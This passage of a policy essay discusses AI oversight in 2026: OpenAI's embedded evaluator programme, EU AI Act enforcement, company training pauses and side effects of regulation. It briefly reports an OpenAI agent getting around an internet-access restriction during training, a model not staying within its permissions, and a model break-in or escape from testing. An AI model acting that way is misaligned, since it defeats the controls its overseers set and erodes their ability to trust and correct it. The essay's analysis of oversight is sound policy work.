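OpenAI's chief executive had promised the same kind of access in September. The company's programme, announced on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, is narrower. It covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Sydney Von Arx, a researcher quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), says that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved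 list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for this work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

These limits matter because the most important fact about the Hugging Face break-in, the alert of 27 June, concerned what staff knew and decided. An assessor who reads only the model's records could miss something like it. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) also objects that OpenAI sets different terms for each assessor. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

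Still, limited access is better than none. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI, checking whether models try to undermine the controls on them. OpenAI has agreed that Apollo may disclose the limits on its work, so readers can at least judge how much to trust a favourable report. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme does not meet the September promise.

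In a separate and earlier project, such access let METR report an acceleration in development at Anthropic that outsiders could not have measured from public models alone. But Anthropic removed much of the supporting detail from the report. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing the causes would show competitors how to go faster, and accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. His reason is a good one, but a company with something to hide could give it too. Giving a regulator the right to read the full version would solve most of this problem.

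### Europe's enforcement powers

The European Commission has more of that kind of authority. Its AI Office began enforcing the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models, order changes and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Inadequate safety measures can cost a company €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, to December 2027, and its rules for AI built into regulated products to August 2028.

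The office sent its first formal questions in late August. It asked some developers of the most advanced models about security, outside testing and monitoring after release. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes such requests as a preliminary step before formal proceedings. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more details, including how many incidents had happened and what the companies had changed since.

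A shortage of staff and of means to check companies' declarations could limit these powers. Stan's newsletter *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reported that the evaluation unit had 36 staff. It also described an open letter arguing that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations and that the EU needs the means to check them.

The other is legal, since some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on the market. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official answers that the Act does not apply during testing but does apply if a model escapes from the test and affects the EU market. On that reading, the Commission could act after a break-in but could not inspect the test that led to it. This gap is larger than the one left by the wording about "reasonably foreseeable" effects,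 because harm has already occurred in the period it leaves out.

### The pauses of 2026

After the summer's incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic also stopped some of their own work. On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity tests and suspended its riskier training exercises for several weeks. In September an OpenAI agent got around a restriction on internet access during training. OpenAI then said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models until it was confident it had better safeguards. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved a model it had planned to release in October because the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions in internal tests.

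The pauses show that an AI company can stop expensive work without a law forcing it to, at least for a few weeks. They are weaker evidence about what companies would do without a public scandal, since OpenAI's staff had decided against stopping the tests on 27 June. The companies also decided for themselves when to restart. In February 2026, according to Semafor, Anthropic had already dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. A company that pauses alone may lose customers to one that doesn't, so a rule that applied to every developer would be easier to keep.

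### When rules have unintended effects

A rule is also an intervention in a socio-technical system, and people adapt to it. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) argues that classifying AI systems by risk encourages companies to design their products around the categories. A firm might split a high-risk product into parts that each look harmless, or pass the risk on to its customers. Compliance can then rise while the harm moves somewhere less visible.

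Paz gives no data, but there is some from other fields. US law restricts logging where endangered woodpeckers nest. Dean Lueck and Jeffrey Michael (2003) found that landowners in North Carolina were more likely to cut their trees, and cut them younger, if woodpeckers lived nearby. Felling the trees early kept the birds from settling, so the restrictions did not apply. The law may still have protected more birds than it harmed, because the finding concerns only private land that the birds had not yet occupied.

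The AI Act could have similar effects. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. But newer models also gain abilities from extra computing while they answer a question, as Kolt and colleagues note. A company could therefore train a model below the threshold and use more computing afterwards. If the Act does not apply during testing, a company also has a reason to keep a dangerous model in internal use for longer, when outsiders know less about it. A duty to report every known incident may discourage managers from looking for incidents, unless the law protects those who report and penalises those who fail to check.

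Paz recommends that regulators simulate how companies might respond to rules and revise the rules as they learn. That is sensible, although a simulation will leave out any response that its designers haven't imagined. Companies also adapt to the absence of rules, so the fact that they adapt to rules is not an argument against rules in general.

Regulators can sometimes estimate a rule's side effects beforehand. In 2005 the US aviation regulator decided not to require child seats on aircraft for children under two. Parents would have had to buy an extra ticket, and the agency calculated that some families would drive instead, which is much more dangerous. It could calculate this because it had accident rates for both roads and aircraft. AI regulators do not yet have comparable figures, so they would need to check, some time after a rule takes effect, whether the harm has fallen or only moved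 elsewhere.
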